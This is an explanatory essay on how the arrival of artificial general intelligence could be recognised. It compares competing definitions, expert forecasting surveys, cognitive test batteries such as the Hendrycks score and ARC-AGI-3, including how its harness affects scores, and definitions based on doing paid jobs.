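# How would we know that artificial general intelligence has arrived, and would we know in time?

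## What is to be detected, and what makes an indicator early or late

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Researchers agree on this much, but they differ on how wide the range must be and on whether the machine must match a typical adult or the best expert in each field. They also have no common test.

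The lack of a test has begun to matter in practice. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics but had produced no large effect on economic output or employment. An observer could reasonably conclude from the mathematics that AGI is close or already here, or just as reasonably conclude from the employment figures that it is still far off.

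### The term, and what it takes to apply it

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001. He suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, published in 2007, which described AGI differently, as AI with a fair degree of self-understanding and self-control that can handle many kinds of complex problem and learn to solve ones it had not known about at the start.

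Gubrud's definition includes a comparison with humans and a reference to useful work. The book's definition has neither, but it adds self-understanding. Two people could therefore agree on everything a machine does and still disagree on whether it is AGI.

Neither wording is an operational definition, which specifies what someone has to observe or measure to decide whether a term applies. The best-known early example for machine intelligence is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. In the game's usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance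 of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

That prediction contains a procedure, a time limit, a kind of judge and a pass mark, and somebody had to choose each of them. An expert judge with an hour would catch machines that fool an average judge in five minutes, so the date on which machines "pass" depends on these choices. The game also measures how well a machine imitates a person in conversation, and it cannot settle whether that amounts to thinking. Every later operational definition of AGI has some version of this problem.

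Having no definition is worse, at least for anyone who wants to check a forecast. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 edition with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the predictions a year later, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that the AGI prediction came with no definition, so it is unclear how anyone would grade it.

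### Capability, deployment, transformation

People who share a definition of AGI can still mean different events by its arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. Capability begins when a system with the relevant ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment begins when people have built that ability into widely used products or ways of working. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

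The stages can be years apart, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that in 2029 a company finishes training a system called Tern, which in the company's own trials does every kind of office work as well as an experienced employee. The company keeps Tern in-house for a year and a half to test it and use it for research, then puts it on sale in 2031. At first Tern costs more to run than a clerk costs to employ, hospitals and insurers wait for their regulators, and the firms that buy it use it for only a few steps of their existing routines. By 2038 most large firms use it somewhere. Employment falls by more than its usual fluctuations only in 2046, after these firms have rebuilt whole departments around Tern.

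In the Tern story, a computer scientist who forecast "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecast "no large effect on jobs until 2045" were both right. Sarma and colleagues, who provide this pair of forecasts, observe that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. The years in the story are arbitrary. The gaps could be much shorter, and a capable enough system might shorten them by helping to deploy itself.

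Which stage matters depends on who has to decide what. If Tern can also break into computer networks, it is a security problem from the day it exists, even if it has no customers. A ministry planning retraining schemes can wait for evidence from the labour market. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

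### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator here is something observable whose value is evidence that AGI is near or has arrived. Economists call early indicators leading and late ones lagging. Permits for new houses, for example, tend to fall before a recession starts, while the average time people stay unemployed keeps rising after the recovery has begun.

Whether an indicator is early or late depends on the event, so the same measurement can lead one event and lag another. In the Tern story, unemployment rises seventeen years after the capability exists, so it is useless for finding out whether somebody has built AGI. It may still lead a political response, since legislators often act on job losses only after voters have suffered them. The number of firms that pay for Tern lags the capability by two years and leads the fall in employment by more than a decade.

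AI research automation, the share of the work of building better AI that AI does itself, is also both a leading and a lagging indicator. Sarma and colleagues call it "the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains", because AI that speeds up AI research could bring the next advances sooner. But it lags behind the ability to do research, because a laboratory hands work over only once it has a system that can do it.

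An indicator can also change some time before a given person is able to see it. Tern's trial scores reach human level in 2029, and the company's staff see them promptly. If the company doesn't publish them until 2031, everyone else gets the signal late.

An early signal is useful only if its probability depends on whether AGI is near. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the signal if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within three years at 20% has prior odds of 1 to 4. A boom in spending on AI chips might be 90% likely if AGI is near and 60% likely if it is not, since investors can be wrong. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises the chance of AGI to only about 27%. A signal that is 90% likely in the first case and 5% likely in the second has a ratio of 18 and raises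 the chance to about 82%. These figures are made up, but the earliest signals are often weak evidence because a false alarm would also produce them.

### How far the date moves with the wording

Forecasts can change before any machine does, so they are about the earliest indicator available. They also show that a predicted date can depend on the definition used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, asked in two ways when machines would outdo people at everything. One question, answered by 1,714 researchers, was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", the point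 at which the same holds for every occupation. Both came with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they concerned capability rather than deployment.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to estimate the probability F(t) that person assigned to the milestone being reached by year t. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average passed 50%. That year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

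The gap is hard to justify logically. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the occupations date was also more than sixty years later in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but offer some guesses. Before giving a date for the full automation of occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

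Sarma and colleagues themselves make that last slip when they describe the full-automation date as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

Even with the same definition, the form of the question affected the answers. Some respondents gave probabilities for set years, and others gave years for set probabilities. The wait until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published curves depend on judgements about how to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and how to combine those curves.

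These forecasts are now much more useful for what they show about wording than for their dates. The same respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey whose median answer for such a problem was still about 2054. In September 2026, only three years after the first survey, OpenAI announced that AI had produced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

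The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer dates from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The survey, conducted in April and May 2026, defined AGI much more tightly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert named 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

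Those years depend on a condition that people who quote them often omit. The panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% in both groups. They then gave a year assuming this happens. An expert with exactly the median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, which makes 60% overall, so such an expert would pass even odds in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it puts the headline date most of a decade later.

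The definition also depends partly on deployment. Tern would not count in 2029, when it is complete but locked in its maker's building, or in its early years of use if it cost more than five times a clerk's wage. The forecast event is agreement among the panelists, so the dates are estimates of when people will recognise AGI, which could be some time after it exists.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, the community's median forecast was about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the need for criteria that a referee can check. Such criteria define the target more narrowly, which makes them easier to meet. Results also depend on who is asked. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39%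 of US adults.

### The positions in dispute

Some researchers would test AI as psychologists test people, and would recognise AGI by human-level scores across the whole range of mental abilities. Others would say instead that AGI has arrived when a system can do most paid jobs. Some economists would rather wait for a break in growth, wages or employment to show up in national statistics. People who expect rapid change watch how long AI can work without people and, above all, how much of AI research it does. Others deny that there is a single threshold, since a system can be far ahead of people in one respect and behind them in another. Some also argue that, whichever approach is used, the most convincing signals will arrive only after governments have lost most of their chance to act.

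## The view that tests of mental ability can show it

The main argument for testing is that it gives results early. A developer can test a system's reasoning, memory and learning as soon as the system exists, without waiting for anyone to buy it or for statisticians to count lost jobs. In the Tern story, the trial scores were the earliest signal. Tests are also the most direct way to check whether a system meets the definition of AGI. If AGI means matching people across a wide range of mental tasks, we can give such tasks to the machine and to people and compare the results.

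Supporters can point to at least one success. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles on which ordinary language models did badly for five years, even as they grew larger. In late 2024 two OpenAI models that work through a problem at length before answering, o1 and o3, began to solve them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the puzzles, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that no other benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) pinpointed this change at the time. The foundation is judging its own test in hindsight, and one success cannot show how often such signals would be right. But the scores did rise first, and coding assistants that depend on such models found a large market over the following year.

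### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify AGI. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of what someone can do and how well they do it. The standard is one such adult, so a system does not need the combined knowledge of every doctor, lawyer and engineer. The definition does not include physical skill.

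They chose which abilities to test using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that most IQ tests now follow. Psychologists developed it by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a method known as factor analysis. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at keeping track of a changing list, psychologists attribute both skills to one underlying ability, working memory.

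Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each of them 10 points, and split the points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. They count an AI that earns all 100 points as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models.

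| Ability | A task of the kind a tester might set | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability for several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
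| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
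| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, because neither could reliably retain what it learned in one conversation for a later one.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed in the spring of 2026 that the then-current GPT-5.4 would improve on the two original scores, especially in memory, but would not reach 100. In August 2026 the test's project page still listed only those two scores. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore have no official score, which limits the test's value as a warning.

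Anyone can work out an unofficial score. The definition describes tasks rather than a fixed list of questions, and testers may use the best tests available and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train a model for the test, but it also means that two honest testers can reach different totals. Giving the ten abilities equal weight rewards breadth, as the designers intended, but it also means that skill with a mouse pointer earns 1 point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

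### What an average hides

An average score can hide a serious weakness. A system that scores 100 in nine of the ten abilities and 0 in long-term memory storage averages 90, which looks close to complete AGI, but it can't retain what it learns and has to be told everything again each day. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this case and recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the overall score.

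Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic instead. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for any weakness, and Fourati replaces it with the generalised mean, which has a dial for how far this may go. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and a dial setting p, the formula is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. For the system with nine scores of 100 and one of 0, the arithmetic mean is 90, but the geometric mean is 0 because the product of the scores is 0. If the weak ability scores 10 instead, the arithmetic mean is 91, the geometric mean 79 and the harmonic mean 53.

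Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a starting score of 57, not 58.

A single zero reduces the geometric and harmonic means to zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, so his table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 when the true value is 0. The choice of that number is arbitrary, yet it strongly affects the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets a geometric mean of 0.25 if the zero is replaced with one millionth, and 0.13 if it is replaced with one billionth.

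The stricter means are also poor early indicators. Fourati considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed. Its total on the Hendrycks scale would rise by only 3 points, to 60, but its true geometric mean would jump from 0 to 54. Someone who watched only the geometric mean would see it stay at zero while the other nine abilities improved, then suddenly rise by about half the scale. The ordinary average gives earlier notice but overstates how complete the system is, so it is safer to watch the full profile than either average.

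A gap also matters less if something else can fill it. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model large amounts of earlier text, and for unreliable recall by letting it search. An employer might not care how a system remembers things if these workarounds succeed, but Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

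### Percentiles instead of a total

In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compare machines with a distribution of people rather than with one imagined adult. They rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled person. A "competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the machine only with people fluent in English.

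Morris and colleagues class the chess computer Deep Blue as exceptional but narrow, and ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as general but only emerging. They think "competent AGI", which requires performing as well as the median skilled person on most non-physical tasks, comes closest to what people had usually meant by AGI. A system has to be capable of these tasks but doesn't have to be deployed, since laws or public opinion can keep a capable system out of use. In the Tern story, Tern would qualify in 2029.

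They did not supply a test, and they left open which tasks it should contain and how many a system must pass. They point out that granting a system a level takes more evidence than denying it. A tester can deny the level by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. To grant it, testers have to keep inventing new tasks until the system's remaining failures are too peculiar to matter in practice.

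In 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a procedure that covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics, which makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, is not a separate faculty in their list, and they measure speed separately.

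Testers first give the system a broad set of private tasks that isolate particular faculties and that an outside party has checked. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They calculate the share of these people that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, and show the results side by side.

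Because there is no overall score, a high score for memory cannot hide a low one for reasoning. Aggregation is still a problem on a smaller scale, since testers have to combine results from many tasks into one score for memory, and Burnell and colleagues do not specify how.

One of their example profiles is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard (½ to the tenth power). People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but a typical adult would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. A machine could therefore be as capable as most people and still not meet the standard.

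No one has yet used the framework to assess a real system. Burnell and colleagues published only hypothetical profiles, and they report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects that most tests measure skills a system already has. With enough practice or training data, a system can score well at chess or on a law exam, but the score is weak evidence of how it would cope with something new. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

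The first version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only basic notions such as objects and shapes. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search, and in 2024 the top score was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined more rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of thirty seconds.

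ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of keys, but nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to experiment, guess what counts as winning, and then win a series of increasingly hard levels.

The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap a little above human efficiency. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last, so an AI that plays the first three at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

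The score counts only a model's moves, not the time or electricity it uses between them. This is a narrower notion of efficiency than the definition of AGI suggests.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 and 30% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September.

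### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's score depends on the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down from one move to the next, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The model's best score with that harness was 99.9%.

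Suppose the members of a chess team are equally strong, but a different member makes each move after reading only the others' notes. The team will lose games that any one member would have won, and will waste a lot of time working out the same positions again. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and, oddly, were higher with no extra reasoning than with a little. With the other harness, every setting scored at least 96.7%.

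OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on puzzle games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this finding, but ARC Prize's own runs with GPT-6 Astra support it.

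So the 37-point gap comes from the test conditions, not from a difference in the model's ability. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) even treats ARC-AGI-3 with a changed description, or without its images, as a different environment, and compares agents only under identical conditions. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it wants to test every company's models in the same way, and because it expects a future AGI to succeed even with so little help. It now publishes results for both sets of conditions.

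The score with memory is probably the better guide for recognising AGI. Human players remember what they were thinking one move ago, and OpenAI's customers use its models with these features switched on. Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test whole systems, although they admit this is a little like saying a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

Some gains clearly reflect the helper's work rather than the model's ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Unlike that harness, the memory features in the GPT-6 Astra test contained no advice about the games. But they don't fill the gap in the Hendrycks table, since remembering a game until it ends is much easier than learning from months of work.

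ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone. With memory, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Some people publicly called the model AGI, but the foundation declined to. Unlike most of life, its games are small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, in which the same move always has the same effect. When the best scores were still tiny, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, had already said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the test would not mean AGI had arrived.

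When ARC Prize published its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It treated a wide gap between people and machines as proof that AGI had not arrived, but it did not treat closing the gap as proof that it had. This is logically sound, because passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes the test will serve as an alarm. Passing raises the odds of AGI only to the extent that a system well short of AGI would have failed.

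### Where scores mislead

A test is saturated when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.43% to saturation in about four months, and by mid-November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97%. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had not expected this and had predicted that AI would keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it could win. Governments relying on a test that saturates this quickly can't get much more than four months' notice.

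Low initial scores on a test are also less informative than they look. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, removed every question that a leading model could already answer. GPT-4o then scored 2.7%. ARC-AGI-3's designers likewise wanted games that were "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If designers look for tasks that machines cannot do, low initial scores mainly show that they found such tasks and do not measure the distance to AGI.

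Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, instead inflates scores. ARC Prize presents its older puzzles to models as grids of numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stands for. Yet the *ARC-AGI-3* report describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly calling 3 green and 6 magenta while reasoning about one of them. Its training data evidently included such puzzles. This does not prove that it had memorised the answers, and the test puzzles were private. But a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, until hardly anything in the private set is new. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to its first two tests, intentionally or not.

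Companies also choose which numbers to announce. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI emphasized the 99.9% score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and revised five of its published metrics afterwards. The headline overstates the harness's role, since a harness would not win any games without the model. But two harnesses and six settings gave twelve scores to choose from, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell how it was picked.

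The evidence for human performance is often weaker than the evidence for machine performance. ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%, and two of those games were each finished by only two people. The private games are harder. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games, not far above the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with its memory switched on.

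The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize adopted this baseline after launch. The original baseline was the second-best player's number of moves, which made the score depend too much on lucky early choices.

ARC-AGI-2 had a similar weakness. Its designers reported that on average 75% of the people who attempted a puzzle solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the many easier public training puzzles raised this average. If so, the typical person scores lower on the harder puzzles, and machines passed that score sooner than the official comparison suggested. For anyone who wants early warning, overestimating the human score is more worrying than underestimating it.

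The most serious doubt is whether a test measures the ability it is named for, which is called construct validity. Human mental tests work partly because abilities go together in people. A child who does well on a short reasoning test will probably do well on other problems too, so we can use the score to estimate abilities the test leaves out. Factor analysis found this pattern in humans, but it may not hold in machines. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for computers. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show how scores on each faculty relate to performance in real work.

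Todd suspects that even a score of 100 on the Hendrycks scale would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a test. In spring 2026 he gave examples of tasks that AI did worse than almost anyone, including organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat it. Neither task is intellectually hard, but both take days and involve other people. This is one reason some researchers prefer to track the length of the tasks AI can finish.

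### Private, interactive and constantly renewed tests

Defenders of testing accept most of these criticisms and answer them with better tests. Their first remedy is to keep much of the test secret. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are different in kind so that practicing on the public ones helps less. ARC Prize shares half of the private games with only a few partners. It uses the other half to test commercial models, and it concedes a small risk of leaks because those models run on their owners' computers.

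Interactive tests are a further safeguard, because a model can't recall the answer to a game it has to discover by playing. The designers rejected levels that random key-pressing would win more than once in 10,000 tries, and they checked that a program for one game was of little use in another. The interactive format is a real improvement on the grid puzzles, but it also created the harness problem, because when a test takes hundreds of moves, the result depends on what the model can remember between moves.

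The main reply is that tests should keep changing. Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks, and ARC Prize describes the gap it tries to measure as a moving target. On this view, the saturation of ARC-AGI-3 is a finding about AI rather than a failure of testing. But a test can take longer to build than to saturate. ARC-AGI-3's designers had three games ready for a preview in July 2025 and released the full test eight months later, after trying 414 candidate games on 486 people. GPT-6 Astra saturated it in less than six months. Scores also start again near zero on each new test, so the series gives separate warnings but no continuous trend that anyone could extrapolate to a date for AGI.

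ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. These abilities are closer to what people hope for and fear from AGI, but they are much harder to score because nobody can say in advance what the right answer is or how many moves a person would need to find it.

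## The view that doing people's jobs shows it

Some people would say that AGI has arrived when AI can do the work that people do for pay. They would judge its work as employers already judge open-ended work, without an answer key. An editor can tell whether an article is fit to print, and a client can tell whether a floor plan is useful, though neither could have written down the right answer beforehand.

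This view has strong arguments in its favour. Most people want to know whether AI can do their work, or the work they pay others to do, and a score for working memory matters to them only if it helps predict that. A trial on real work tests it directly. If a system prepares tax returns as well as an accountant, nobody needs a theory of mental abilities to see that it can do so, which removes much of the doubt about construct validity. Work also seems harder to fake than an exam, because each client's records are new, so a model can't have memorised the return, and because a wrong figure costs somebody money.

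### How much work, and compared with whom

In 2005, the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Thousands of special-purpose machines could together reach 100% without any of them being generally intelligent. Nilsson wanted researchers to instead build general systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs.

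The best-known wording of this view is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The term has also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied certain rights to the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues adopt a similar definition, but they accept performance "at or above human level" and do not require autonomy. A system that equals people at most work but needs a supervisor would meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

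"High-level machine intelligence", the term used in the expert surveys, is stricter because it covers every task. Some forecasters instead look for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick (2026) uses a milder version, which requires only that AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualifies.

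| Definition | How much work | Physical work | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | A fraction of jobs, with no pass mark | Not excluded | An acceptable worker | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Charter | Most, without a choice between number and value | Not stated | "Humans" | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Included, read literally | Human workers | Lower than theirs |
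| Top-expert AI | Virtually all mental tasks | Excluded | The best experts | Not stated |
| Mollick | Most intellectual tasks done with a computer | Excluded | Most experts | Not stated |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is long because it fills in every column, including a standard of 90th-percentile professionals and a limit of five times the human cost. The gaps in shorter definitions matter because forecasts depend on the definition used. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

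The word "most" in the Charter could refer to the value of work or the number of workers who do it. If an economy has 100 workers, of whom 80 earn $30,000 a year and 20 earn $150,000, the 20 higher earners make $3 million of the $5.4 million total. AI that can replace only those 20 can do about 56% of the work by value but 20% by number. AI that can replace only the other 80 can do 80% of the work by number but about 44% by value.

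Counting by value also means that AI can stop meeting the definition because its work gets cheaper. If AI took over the 20 well-paid jobs and did the same work for a tenth of the price, buyers would spend $300,000 on that work and still spend $2.4 million on the rest. The AI's share of the value would fall from 56% to 11%, so it would no longer do most of the economically valuable work. A definition by value therefore needs to fix prices at a particular date, and the Charter doesn't specify one.

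Whether physical work counts makes an even larger difference. Mollick acknowledges that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Robots have recently improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, reports that on five benchmarks the best system completed 43% of tasks at least 80% of the time in November, up from 25% three months earlier. In the year before that, the share had risen only from 17% to 25%. But robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, so a definition that includes nursing and plumbing is much harder to meet than one that covers only computer work.

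### Four trials on real work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the autumn of 2025 the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, and scores were rising at a roughly steady rate. Models did better when they had more time to reason, more background on the task and better supporting software.

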